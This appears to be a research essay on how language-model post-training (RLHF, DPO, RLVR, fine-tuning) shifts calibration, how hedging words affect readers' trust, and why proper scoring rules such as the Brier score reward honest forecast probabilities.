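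Better accuracy probably explains most of Llama's improvement in calibration. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its accuracy with written working rose from 55% to 74%, and its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. By that estimate, Llama's average confidence rose slightly, from 98.5% before PPO to 99.6% after it.

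Another of their training runs shows the reward model's influence more clearly. The prompts in ordinary PPO didn't ask for a confidence number, so the reward model had none to score. In this run, the researchers kept the same reward model but asked for a confidence number in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. By the same estimate, Llama's average confidence on the common-sense questions was 93% before training, 94% after ordinary PPO and almost 100% after PPO with the added requests. Mistral's rose less, from 94% to 96%.

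### Two ways to correct the reward

Leng and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, PPO-M, gives the reward model extra training on copies of the same reply that state different confidence levels. The model learns to score the better reply higher when its stated confidence is high, and the worse reply higher when its stated confidence is low. The corrected reward model (last row of the table) usually scores worse replies higher when they state low confidence, as intended, but it still favors high confidence on them in 38% of cases.

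The second remedy, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

reward = r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the reply without its confidence line, m is a running average of past scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A reply that scores one point above average gains 0.8 points if it states 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it states 10%. For a reply one point below average, the gain and loss are reversed.

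These are the calibration errors for Llama3-8B on two of the six datasets:

| Training | Common-sense questions, direct answer | GSM8K, with written working |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.208 | 0.437 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.173 | 0.257 |
| PPO with confidence requests | 0.222 | 0.255 |
| PPO-M | 0.121 | 0.191 |
| PPO-C | 0.046 | 0.155 |

PPO-M had a lower calibration error than ordinary PPO in 23 of 24 comparisons across both models, six datasets and two prompt styles, and PPO-C had a lower error in all 24. Accuracy stayed about the same. A version of PPO-M for DPO also lowered Mistral's calibration error on the common-sense questions from 0.185 to 0.068 when the model wrote out its working.

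The remedies mostly lowered confidence and did less to help the models tell right answers from wrong ones. On the common-sense questions, one of Llama's right answers got more confidence than one of its wrong answers 58% of the time after ordinary PPO, 56% after PPO-M and 58% after PPO-C, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

PPO-C's formula also gives a model no incentive to state a moderate number. The reward changes by the same amount for each added point of confidence, so the best number to state is 100% if the reply is expected to beat the average and 0% if it is expected to fall short. The formula therefore isn't a proper scoring rule. It worked in these experiments because the models started out far too confident, and penalizing confident bad replies lowered their confidence.

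### A dislike of doubt

Reward models learn from people's choices between replies, so they can pick up people's preferences about confident language. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project and the human choices behind it. When the model scored replies to questions about capital cities, plain statements averaged 4.03. Replies with a strengthener, such as "I'm certain it's", scored 0.82, and replies with a weakener, such as "I think it's", scored −1.86.

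The human choices in the reward model's training data show no preference for strengtheners, which appeared in 2.72% of the replies people chose and 2.95% of those they rejected. Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of chosen replies and 5.02% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, people picked plain replies 9% more often than strengthened ones, and weakened replies 8% less often than strengthened ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people are biased against expressions of uncertainty but not in favor of certainty.

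These differences are small, and replies in such datasets differ in many other ways, so the wording may not have caused the choices. Even so, the finished models fit the pattern. Among OpenAI's older GPT-3 models, the base version and the one with supervised fine-tuning used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the RLHF version used more strengtheners. The LLaMA-2 base and chat models differed in the same way.

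Both studies suggest that reward models push assistants away from hedging, but neither tested a reward model on forecasts. A low number can be a confident forecast, since "a 3% chance that the bill passes" commits to more than "a 50% chance". A reward model that scores large numbers higher would raise every event probability, while one that favors decisive replies would push probabilities toward 0% or 100%. One that only penalizes expressions of doubt might lead the assistant to drop "I'm not sure" but keep the 50%. Researchers could check which of these happens by having reward models score the same forecast with different probabilities.

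### Rewards for correct answers only

RLVR usually rewards a model only for correct answers. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) explain in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* that a confident error then gets the same score as a cautious wrong guess, so calibration can get worse while accuracy improves.

If the reward ignores the stated number, that number can stay wherever earlier training left it. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models usually start with a narrow set of high values, which they give for right and wrong answers alike. RLVR may also raise the number indirectly. If replies that state 95% are right slightly more often than replies that state 70%, training will reinforce the 95% replies more, including the number itself.

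Sarfati and colleagues studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained with a form of RLVR to answer open questions about future news events in a few words and state its confidence. They sampled ten forecasts for each of 296 questions at ten different settings for randomness, and the model was overconfident throughout. So even a model trained specifically on future events can give probabilities that are too extreme. They also trained small classifiers to predict from the model's internal activity whether each forecast was right. These were much better calibrated than the model's written confidence, which suggests that the internal activity contained information about the model's reliability that its written confidence didn't reflect.

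Token probabilities are different, because the reward acts on them directly. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, explain why training on likelihood should preserve their calibration while training on rewards should not. A base model learns by raising the probability of the text that actually comes next, and supervised fine-tuning works the same way. Suppose a model faces many similar questions, A is the right answer to 70% of them, B is right for the rest, and the model can't tell which are which. If it gives A a probability of q, its average score under likelihood training is

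0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q)

This is highest at q = 0.7, the true frequency. With a reward of 1 for each right answer, the average is instead

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

This keeps rising until q = 1, so the model gets the most reward by always answering A. That strategy is sensible, since A is the best guess every time, but the token probability no longer shows that the guess is wrong 30% of the time.

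Xie and colleagues apply this argument to PPO and to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm common in RLVR that compares several replies to the same question. Both raise the probability of any reply that does even slightly better than expected, and repeated updates can bring that probability close to 1. DPO also pushes probabilities toward the extremes, but it does so by rewarding the model for widening the gap between the preferred and the rejected reply, relative to the model it started from, regardless of how probable either reply is. Most preference pairs have only one label, so the training score keeps improving as the gap grows.

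We can infer the direction of the push from the argument, but not its size, which depends on how long training lasts and how strongly developers penalize the model for moving away from its starting point.

Xie and colleagues tested the argument by training Qwen3-4B further in three ways on the same data from seven sets of tasks. In the table, separation is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

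| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | Separation | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning worked far better than the other methods. Calibration error fell slightly under both GRPO and DPO, and separation got worse only under DPO, although Xie and colleagues write in their summary that both methods "degraded confidence reliability". They attribute the drop in calibration error to better accuracy, which accounts for most of the drop under GRPO and about two-thirds of it under DPO.

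The model they started with had already been through GRPO at its developer, Alibaba, so the experiment can show that more reinforcement learning failed to repair the damage, but not that reinforcement learning caused it. The fine-tuning data also included examples in which the model judged whether an answer was correct, with the right verdict as the target, a skill that ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations doesn't teach.

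### Following one model through its training

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of each training stage. They tested Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama-3.1-8B whose developers released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after each stage. They asked every checkpoint 22,267 factual questions and counted confident errors, which they defined as wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. They also measured the entropy of the first token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many options.

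| Tülu 3 checkpoint | Confident errors | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.28% | 3.63 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 1.16% | 2.82 |
| After DPO | 2.79% | 2.15 |
| After RLVR | 3.83% | 1.94 |

Each stage pushed token probabilities outward. Answer length was about the same at every stage, so it doesn't explain the change. But each checkpoint builds on the previous one, so the table doesn't show what RLVR would do to a model that had skipped DPO.

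Supervised fine-tuning quadrupled the confident errors here, although it produced the best calibration in Xie and colleagues' experiment. Likelihood training matches a model's probabilities to its training text, which helps calibration only if the text reflects what the model knows. The writer of an example conversation usually knows the answer and states it without hedging. A model that imitates those answers without the same knowledge learns to sound just as definite when it is guessing. Xie and colleagues avoided this on open-ended tasks by training the model on its own correct answers.

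Huang and colleagues also tested the DPO mechanism by limiting how far training could widen the gap between replies, with a tighter limit where the model was less certain. In Mistral-7B, this reduced confident errors by up to 35% compared with standard DPO.

Post-training can distort the scale of a model's probabilities but leave some of the information in them. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) finds that RLHF compresses token entropy into a narrow range whether the answer is right or wrong. After Platt scaling, the probabilities were well calibrated but still gave a user very little information. The calibration error fell from 0.182 to 0.021, while the Brier score fell only from 0.285 to 0.247.

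Written confidence also moves away from the middle after post-training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six base models and their post-trained versions with the same plain-text prompt. The average calibration error of the written percentages was 0.39 for the base models and 0.55 for the post-trained versions. Part of that error arises because the models tend to endorse any answer they are shown.

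### Safety training and written rules

Halawi and colleagues suspected that safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and be careful with risky ones, pushes probabilities toward the middle. A model that learns to avoid commitment on dangerous topics might do the same on harmless forecasts by giving a number near 50%, the least committal answer.

Developers' written rules discourage needless hedging. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should be calibrated about its own confidence. It lists "needless caveats" among the faults of an overcautious assistant and warns against vague answers that are "dishonestly diplomatic". The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, ranked possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and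 a confident wrong answer.

With a ranking like this, how often a model should hedge depends on the point gaps between outcomes. Suppose the five outcomes score 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points. A model then does best by answering confidently when it is more than 50% sure and not answering when it is less sure, so it never gains by hedging. If a confident wrong answer loses 4 points instead of 2, hedging becomes the best choice when the model is between 50% and 75% sure. If developers penalize confident errors heavily enough, even a model that follows the ranking perfectly will give hedged answers.

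Written rules describe what a company wants, but training may have other effects. The studies that claim training in refusal or caution moves numerical forecasts did not test that claim. Neither Halawi and colleagues nor Alur and colleagues, who suspect RLHF, compared a model before and after the training they blame.

Researchers could test directly whether safety training causes hedging by training two copies of a model that differ only in whether their data include refusals and cautious replies, then giving both the same forecasting questions. If it does, the effect should probably be stronger for questions about deaths or elections than for questions about sports. The researchers would have to count refusals separately so that their software doesn't record them as 50% forecasts.

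### Imitating forecasters

A model can learn to hedge without any human feedback by imitating people who write "50%" when they have no idea, or who stay near 50% because they know they are missing information. A model that has read more than any of them but copies their numbers will also copy caution it doesn't need. Halawi and colleagues applied crowd-based filters to their training data, which could have the same effect, but they didn't measure how much the filters moved the model's forecasts.

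Learning from outcomes can have the opposite effect. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes a method in which a model writes pairs of forecasts, and DPO then trains it to prefer whichever forecast came closer to the actual outcome. A control version received the same training with random labels. The results for Microsoft's Phi-4 show how the forecasts shifted:

| Phi-4 14B | Brier score below 0.05 | Brier score above 0.5 |
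|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 21.0% | 7.3% |
| Random labels | 20.4% | 6.4% |
| Real outcomes | 35.7% | 8.9% |

A Brier score below 0.05 means that the forecast was within about 22 points of the outcome, so the trained model made far more forecasts that were bold and right. It also made slightly more that were badly wrong, but its average accuracy improved significantly. Phi-4 had already been through post-training, so the assistant still had room to improve by becoming bolder. The figures don't show how much of the gain came from better judgment and how much from better use of the scale. The method also favors boldness itself, because if an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 95% will be closer to the outcome than a forecast of 70% seven times in ten.

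Training on outcomes can also make a model's forecasts too cautious. A single outcome reveals little about whether a forecast was good, and feedback arrives late. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that under some training setups, rewards based only on outcomes may encourage models to fall back on base rates. If about 40% of the training questions resolve yes, such a model would give many forecasts near 40%, which users would see as hedges. The survey does not measure whether this happens.

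The prompt alone can also make forecasts more cautious, so comparisons of training stages need to use the same prompt for every stage.

### Models that can describe a distribution but not sample from it

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports another effect of training that doesn't require RLHF. The researchers told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and asked it 200 times. It answered A every time. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of its replies. But when they asked it to describe the 70–30 distribution in a single reply, it gave the right figures.

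The error is the share of probability that would have to move to make the model's answers match the target. Across five tasks, the average error was 0.03 when GPT-4o described the distribution and 0.52 when it sampled one answer at a time. Step-by-step instructions for sampling barely helped, because they required the model to pick a random number first.

Jang and colleagues then compared base models with their tuned versions. The average sampling error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 in Qwen2.5-7B. Mistral's developer describes its tuning as supervised fine-tuning without RLHF, so RLHF can't be the only cause. In OLMo-2, a fully open model, the error grew at every stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. Training Qwen further on ordinary text and code, without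 instructions, caused no such increase.

The researchers also varied the strength of the tuning. They took the difference between OLMo-2's weights (the numbers that training changes) before and after supervised fine-tuning, and added different amounts of it to the base model. The error grew steadily as they added more, reaching 0.32 at 100% of the difference and 0.41 at 125%. The prompt stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the tuning itself caused the worse sampling.

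The study helps explain why token probabilities and written probabilities can disagree in the same model. Tuning can push the token probability of "A" close to 100% while the model still writes 70% when asked for a probability. Evidence that post-training sharpens token probabilities therefore can't rule out hedging in written forecasts.

The effect may reach written forecasts in another way, since a model also chooses the tokens of its number. If 60%, 65% and 70% all seem reasonable, a tuned model may write the same one nearly every time, as GPT-4o did with 42. Its repeated forecasts would agree closely, and many questions would get the same few numbers. The study doesn't show whether those numbers would be near the middle or near the ends.

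### An experiment that would decide it

Most of the measured effects of training push probabilities away from the middle, and they concern token probabilities or confidence in answers. Safety training, imitation and noisy outcomes could plausibly push event forecasts toward the middle, but no measurements compare forecasts from before and after such training.

Researchers could settle much of this by taking one open model with a checkpoint from every stage, such as Tülu 3 or OLMo-2, and asking the base, fine-tuned, preference-trained and RLVR versions the same forecasting questions. The events would have to postdate all the training data and have known outcomes. Every version would get the same news articles and the same plain-text prompt, with a few worked examples because a base model can't be relied on to follow instructions. A second round could add the chat format for the later versions.

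They would record both the token probability of "Yes" and the probability the model writes out, before and after it reasons in writing. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation (learning from another model) change calibration differently at different points in the reasoning, so a single measurement at the end could miss an effect or place it at the wrong point.

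For each version, the researchers would then fit the recalibration slope, which is above 1 when forecasts are too close to 50%. Comparing only how extreme the forecasts are wouldn't be enough, because a version that understands the news better should give more extreme ones. If the slope is near 1 in the base model and rises after preference training, that would support the claim about RLHF. If it is already above 1 in the base model, the hedging more likely comes from the text the model learned from. If it falls at each stage, training makes event forecasts bolder, as it does with answers.

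About a thousand questions would be enough to detect a moderate effect. If the log odds of the forecasts have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the slope is about 0.08 with 1,000 questions and about 0.55 with 23, the number Schoenegger and Park had. A slope of 1.73, the factor by which Alur and colleagues stretched their system's forecasts, would be easy to detect with 1,000 questions.

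The stages build on one another, so a change after DPO could depend on the fine-tuning before it. To separate their effects, researchers would have to train versions of the model that skip a stage or leave out the safety data.

Parts of this experiment have been done. Huang and colleagues gave all four Tülu 3 checkpoints the same test, but used factual questions and token probabilities. Jang and colleagues did this for OLMo-2, but with artificial distributions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used real forecasting questions and compared two stages of training. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on forecasts written by Grok-3-mini, then applied GRPO with a reward designed for forecasting. Calibration was much better after the second stage, and nearly perfect. Reinforcement learning can evidently improve a forecaster's calibration when the reward depends on the stated probability.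 But Qwen3-8B had already been through reinforcement learning before the first stage, so the comparison has no base model, and neither stage was ordinary preference training.

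## What do hedging words tell the reader, and what does a noncommittal answer cost?

Most people who ask an assistant a question don't ask for a probability, so the only sign of doubt they get is a phrase such as "I think" or "probably". These phrases are hedges in the everyday sense, but they count as hedging in the sense used so far only when they express more doubt than the model's evidence supports. An "I think" in front of a guess doesn't count, because the doubt it expresses is accurate.

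### Hedges nobody asked for

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, measured how often models use hedging phrases without being prompted to. They asked five open models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail removed. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led no longer named him. Two raters then labelled each answer "hedged" if it contained phrases such as "I think" or "might", "assertive" if it contained words such as "definitely", and "qualified", the middle level, if it was a plain statement.

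The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. That unhedged share ranged from 60.8% for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super.

Sadi and colleagues summarize this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the measure of separation used in the training experiments. Applied to wording, it is the chance that a wrong answer is phrased more cautiously than a right one, with ties counting as half. The models scored 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. In about two-thirds of the pairs of one wrong and one right answer, neither contains a hedge, so the wording gives a reader almost no help in telling them apart.

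The hedges carried some information, since hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%. But hedges were so rare that discarding every hedged answer would lower the error rate only from about 44% to 40%.

Removing a detail from a question gave the models an obvious reason for doubt. They asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. They answered the rest and got 52.0% of those answers wrong, compared with 39.1% for the full questions. Yet they hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions, only slightly more than the 22.3% for full questions, and the difference could be due to chance. Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing information or stated an assumption.

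The 75.3% figure somewhat overstates how sure the wrong answers sounded, because the raters counted words such as "likely" as qualifications rather than hedges. The researchers also told the models to answer concisely, which may have removed some hedges. Reward models that penalize weakened statements may also make hedges rare.

### Does "probably" mean the same thing twice?

A model might use hedging words differently from people but consistently enough that readers could learn what it means by them. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency. They estimated a model's confidence in a statement by asking the same question several more times and counting how many of the new answers did not contradict the statement. They then averaged this confidence for each hedging phrase.

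Within one set of questions, a phrase's average confidence was typically 8 to 16 points from the model's confidence in a particular statement. Applying the averages to a different set of questions raised the error to between 12 and 29 points. For most models, the phrases seemed to rank in a similar order from one set to the next, but much of this agreement came from including statements with no hedge. Without them, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A reader can therefore learn something from whether these models hedged at all, but much less from whether they wrote "probably" or "perhaps".

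Putting a known probability into words is easier, and the best models do it well. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated forecasts, each consisting of 100 estimates of the same risk. The models picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the estimate was. The score, which has a maximum of 1, measures whether stronger phrases went with higher values. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood but 0.37 on certainty, and no model scored above 0.40 on certainty. They all relied on a few moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain". Stating the relevant figures in the prompt didn't help.

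The certainty test is harsh, though, because its score penalizes models for leaving phrases unused. The least certain forecasts had a standard deviation of only about seven points, so "completely uncertain" would never have described them well. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues instead scored the models against the spread of the estimates, GPT-5.4 reached 0.57. They also acknowledge that some of the caution may be appropriate in medical contexts.

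### How readers respond

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, asked bilingual participants to imagine getting help with hard geography questions from an AI. Participants saw only the opening of each answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on strongly worded openings 65% of the time on average, ranging from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese.

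The researchers had separately prompted GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to express its certainty while answering exam questions. Its strongly worded answers were wrong 11% of the time in English and 15% in Japanese. Multiplying each error rate by the rate at which readers relied on strong wording in that language gives the chance that a reader relies on a strongly worded answer that is wrong, about 7% in English and 12% in Japanese.

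GPT-4o hedged more often in Japanese than in English, but the same people relied more on hedged answers in Japanese, which reduced the protection the extra hedging gave them. Japanese speakers use hedging phrases routinely, so a reader has reason to discount them. An assistant that hedged every answer in English could teach its users to discount its hedges.

Leaving out the hedge also affects how much people rely on an answer. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on plain statements even more than on strongly worded ones. Most of the wrong answers that Sadi and colleagues collected were in the level that includes plain statements.

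### Too many hedges, or hedges in the wrong places

An assistant can hedge too often or hedge the wrong answers. An experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) separates these two faults. In it, 210 participants saw recorded conversations in which a person who couldn't see the board told an AI which puzzle pieces to place. The AI had placed the right piece only 36% of the time. Each participant saw one version of the AI's messages and said whether they would accept each move.

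| Version | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, and hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, and hedges where the AI was unsure | 60% | 50% |

With the original messages, participants could not tell right moves from wrong ones. The description and the well-placed hedges each cut acceptance of wrong moves by about 21 points.

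The last two versions used the same wording and nearly the same number of hedges, and participants thought the AI sounded about equally confident in both. In one version, the researchers used the answer key to put all 36 hedges on wrong moves. In the other, they added a hedge whenever the AI's own stated probabilities showed enough doubt, which put 29 hedges on wrong moves and 13 on right ones. Hedging at random would have done almost as well, since 64% of all moves were wrong. Acceptance of the 13 right moves that were hedged fell from 87% to 49%.

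Well-placed hedges clearly worked better than the AI's own. The AI's own hedges may have been worse than none, but that difference was not statistically significant. Participants were judging recordings, so they could not ask the AI what it meant.

Earlier evidence on hedged advice is harder to interpret. According to *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that when a model hedged in the first person, people trusted its answers less and were less inclined to follow them, but got more of their own answers right. Poelitz and colleagues say the same experiment showed no gain in accuracy. In a study of medical questions, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking the uncertain words in an answer helped some participants see what to check, while others trusted the AI regardless.

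Hedging too often is like shading every forecast toward 50%, and readers can in principle correct for it. Hedging in the wrong places is more like poor resolution, which no correction can fix. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can correct for biased confidence. They had 200 participants judge whether an AI was right from its stated confidence alone, and told them the answer each time. When the AI's confidence was consistently too low, participants' accuracy rose from 62% in the first ten rounds to 88% in the last ten. With unbiased confidence, it rose from 62% to 86%.

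Those conditions were unusually favorable. The AI's confidence separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, and the feedback was immediate, whereas a user who asks about an election may wait months to find out. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 126 people identify photographs of cities with an AI's help. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Most people did not notice when its confidence was off. Its advice raised participants' accuracy by 6.5 points at 60% confidence, 11.9 at 70% and 7.2 at 80%. People who saw the underconfident AI rejected more of its correct advice. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants about the miscalibration and gave them feedback. About three-quarters then recognized it, but they also trusted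 the AI's answers less, and their results did not improve.

### When a hedged number costs something

The harm from a hedged forecast depends on the decision the user makes with it. Suppose a user can pay $30 to prevent a loss of $100, which is worthwhile if the chance of the loss is above 30%. If the true chance is 10% and the assistant says 35%, the user pays $30 to avoid an expected loss of $10 and ends up $20 worse off on average. If the true chance is 90% and the assistant says 60%, the user pays either way, so the hedge makes no difference. Hedging is harmful only when the user's threshold, here 30%, lies between the stated probability and the true one.

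A user who only needs to know which of two outcomes is more likely has a threshold of 50%, and loses nothing from hedging as long as the forecast stays on the correct side of it. Hedging hurts users whose thresholds are closer to 0% or 100%. For example, someone who can pay 5 to avert a loss of 100 should pay only if the risk is above 5%, so they will waste the money if the assistant reports a 1% risk as 10%.

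An assistant rarely knows the user's threshold, so consider many users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Measure all costs as a share of the possible loss, so that a user with threshold c pays c for the precaution. Let p be the true chance and q the stated one. Users with c outside the range between p and q decide correctly. Those inside it choose wrongly, and their regret is |p − c|, the gap between the cost of the precaution and the expected loss. This regret is near zero for thresholds close to p and rises steadily to |p − q| for thresholds close to q. Over all thresholds it adds up to the area of a triangle whose base and height are both |p − q|:

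average regret = ½(p − q)²

Saying 60% instead of 90% therefore leaves users worse off by an average of 4.5 for every 100 at stake, although the user in the example lost nothing by it. Saying 35% instead of 10% leaves them worse off by an average of 3.1.

The Brier score measures the same thing on a different scale. If the true chance is p and the forecaster says q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². The forecaster can't avoid the first term, and the average regret is half the second. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces the link between the Brier score and users' losses to work from 1966. It states the link without the factor of one half, though its table of costs implies that factor. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) removes the factor by doubling all the costs.

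The table applies this to the four forecasters from the earlier example, where the true chance is 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.1 on the rest. It gives the average regret per question when the possible loss is 100.

| Forecaster | Threshold 5% | Threshold 30% | Threshold 50% | Evenly spread thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 0.9 or 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Certain: 1 or 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
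| Hedger: 0.6 or 0.4 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 8 |

The constant 50% forecast is the most harmful overall, even though it is perfectly calibrated here. But a user with a threshold of 5% would do better with either noncommittal forecaster than with the one who rounds to certainty, because that forecaster calls a 10% risk impossible and the user skips a precaution worth taking.

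Real thresholds aren't spread evenly between 0% and 100%. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) objects that the Brier score counts a threshold of 90% as much as one of 5%, even for someone who uses only one of them. Flores and colleagues propose averaging only over a plausible range, such as 5% to 20% for a decision about a biopsy. They also show that the logarithmic score gives more weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%, so that a threshold of 5% counts about five times as much as one of 50%.

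### The case for caution

Many decisions in medicine and law have probability thresholds near 0% or 100%. A doctor may order a cheap test for a serious disease that has a 5% chance of being present, and a court should not convict on an 80% chance of guilt. Unjustified certainty is especially harmful in these decisions. A model that tends to be overconfident would serve the people making them better by giving less extreme probabilities. This wouldn't be hedging, because the model's evidence never supported the extreme ones.

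High stakes alone don't justify changing a probability that the evidence supports. A patient who dreads missing an illness will already get tested at a low probability. If the assistant also raises a 2% risk to 10% because the illness is serious, it counts the stakes twice. Moving toward 50% can also make an estimate less cautious, such as when a 90% chance of serious illness becomes something like 60%.

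This argument assumes that users know their thresholds and weigh the advice against them, but many may not. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), being able to consult an AI nearly eliminated people's willingness to withhold an answer, even when all of its advice was wrong. If users stop expressing doubt once an assistant has answered, the uncertainty stated in its answer may be the only warning they get. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that explaining the risks of health chatbots generally lowered people's trust in them more than a standard disclaimer did, most consistently for medical questions. However, a general warning doesn't identify which answers are wrong, and lower trust helps only with those answers.

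Cautious probabilities can also improve people's own calibration. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the chance that images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells, first alone and then with an AI that was right 94% of the time. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy, another saw corrected probabilities, and a third saw only its verdicts. In a final test without the AI, only the first group had become better calibrated, and its calibration error (the reliability term) had fallen by about a third. All three groups improved about equally at telling the cells apart. The novices' estimates had started out far too extreme, and the cautious AI evidently moderated them. Because the final test was done without the AI, it doesn't show that cautious probabilities lead to better decisions while the AI is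 advising.

A single probability also leaves out how much evidence supports it. This doesn't matter to a user who has to decide immediately, but it can matter a great deal to one who can wait. Suppose the user with a threshold of 30% hears "35%". If the figure comes from a long record, the user should pay the 30. But it may depend on one news report that is equally likely to be confirmed or denied tomorrow, which would move the risk to 65% or 5%. A user who waits will pay 30 half the time and otherwise accept an expected loss of 5, for an average cost of 17.5. The user needs a sentence about the news report to see that waiting is worth 12.5, and shading 35% toward 50% would not provide that information.

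## Can a scoring rule teach a model to commit when it should?

The Brier score reflects how much wrong probabilities harm users whose thresholds for acting vary widely, so it is a natural reward for training. Such a reward teaches a model to report its probabilities honestly only if no other strategy gets a higher reward.

Suppose that an event has a chance p, given the model's evidence, and the model states q. With probability p the event happens and the Brier penalty is (1 − q)². Otherwise the penalty is q². On average the model loses

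p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

If a model believes an event has probability p but states q, its expected penalty under the Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is the same whatever the model states, and the second is zero only if q equals p. The model therefore minimizes its expected penalty by stating the probability it believes, and hedging adds (q − p)² to that penalty.

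The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the stated probability q and the outcome, a model whose evidence supports 70% would lose 0.7 − 0.4q on average, so it would do best by stating 100%.

### Near-certainties

The logarithmic score, the other common proper rule, gives a penalty of −ln of the probability that the model assigned to the actual outcome. The expected extra penalty for stating q instead of p is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which ProbabilityBench uses. The two rules penalize hedging very differently near 0% and 100%. In each row below, the model's number is four percentage points from what its evidence supports.

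| Evidence supports | Model states | Extra Brier penalty | Extra log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 0.0016 | 0.003 |
| 90% | 86% | 0.0016 | 0.007 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.0016 | 0.025 |

The scores have different units, so only values in the same column can be compared. Under the Brier score, a model that gives 95% for a 99% event loses no more than one that gives 54% for a coin toss. Under the log score, it loses about eight times as much. The difference between 95% and 99% matters to anyone acting on small risks, because 95% implies five times as many failures.

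The log score's weakness is its unlimited penalty. A model that gives 1% to an event that happens loses 4.6, and one that gives 0% loses an infinite amount. Developers who train with it have to keep the stated probabilities slightly above 0% and below 100%.

### Why honest scoring already favors commitment

An honest forecaster's average Brier penalty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the evidence supports 50%, 0.09 when it supports 90% and 0.01 when it supports 99%. To get the lower penalty, a model has to find better evidence, by searching further or reasoning more carefully. If it says 90% when its evidence supports only 50%, its average penalty rises to 0.41.

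Better evidence lowers the average penalty, even though it sometimes moves the forecast toward 50%. Suppose a model forecasts 70%, with an expected penalty of 0.21, and can run a search that is equally likely to move its forecast to 90% or to 50%. Its expected penalty after the search is (0.09 + 0.25)/2, or 0.17. The reduction of 0.04 equals the variance of the new probabilities around the old one. Over many questions, this is the resolution term in Murphy's formula.

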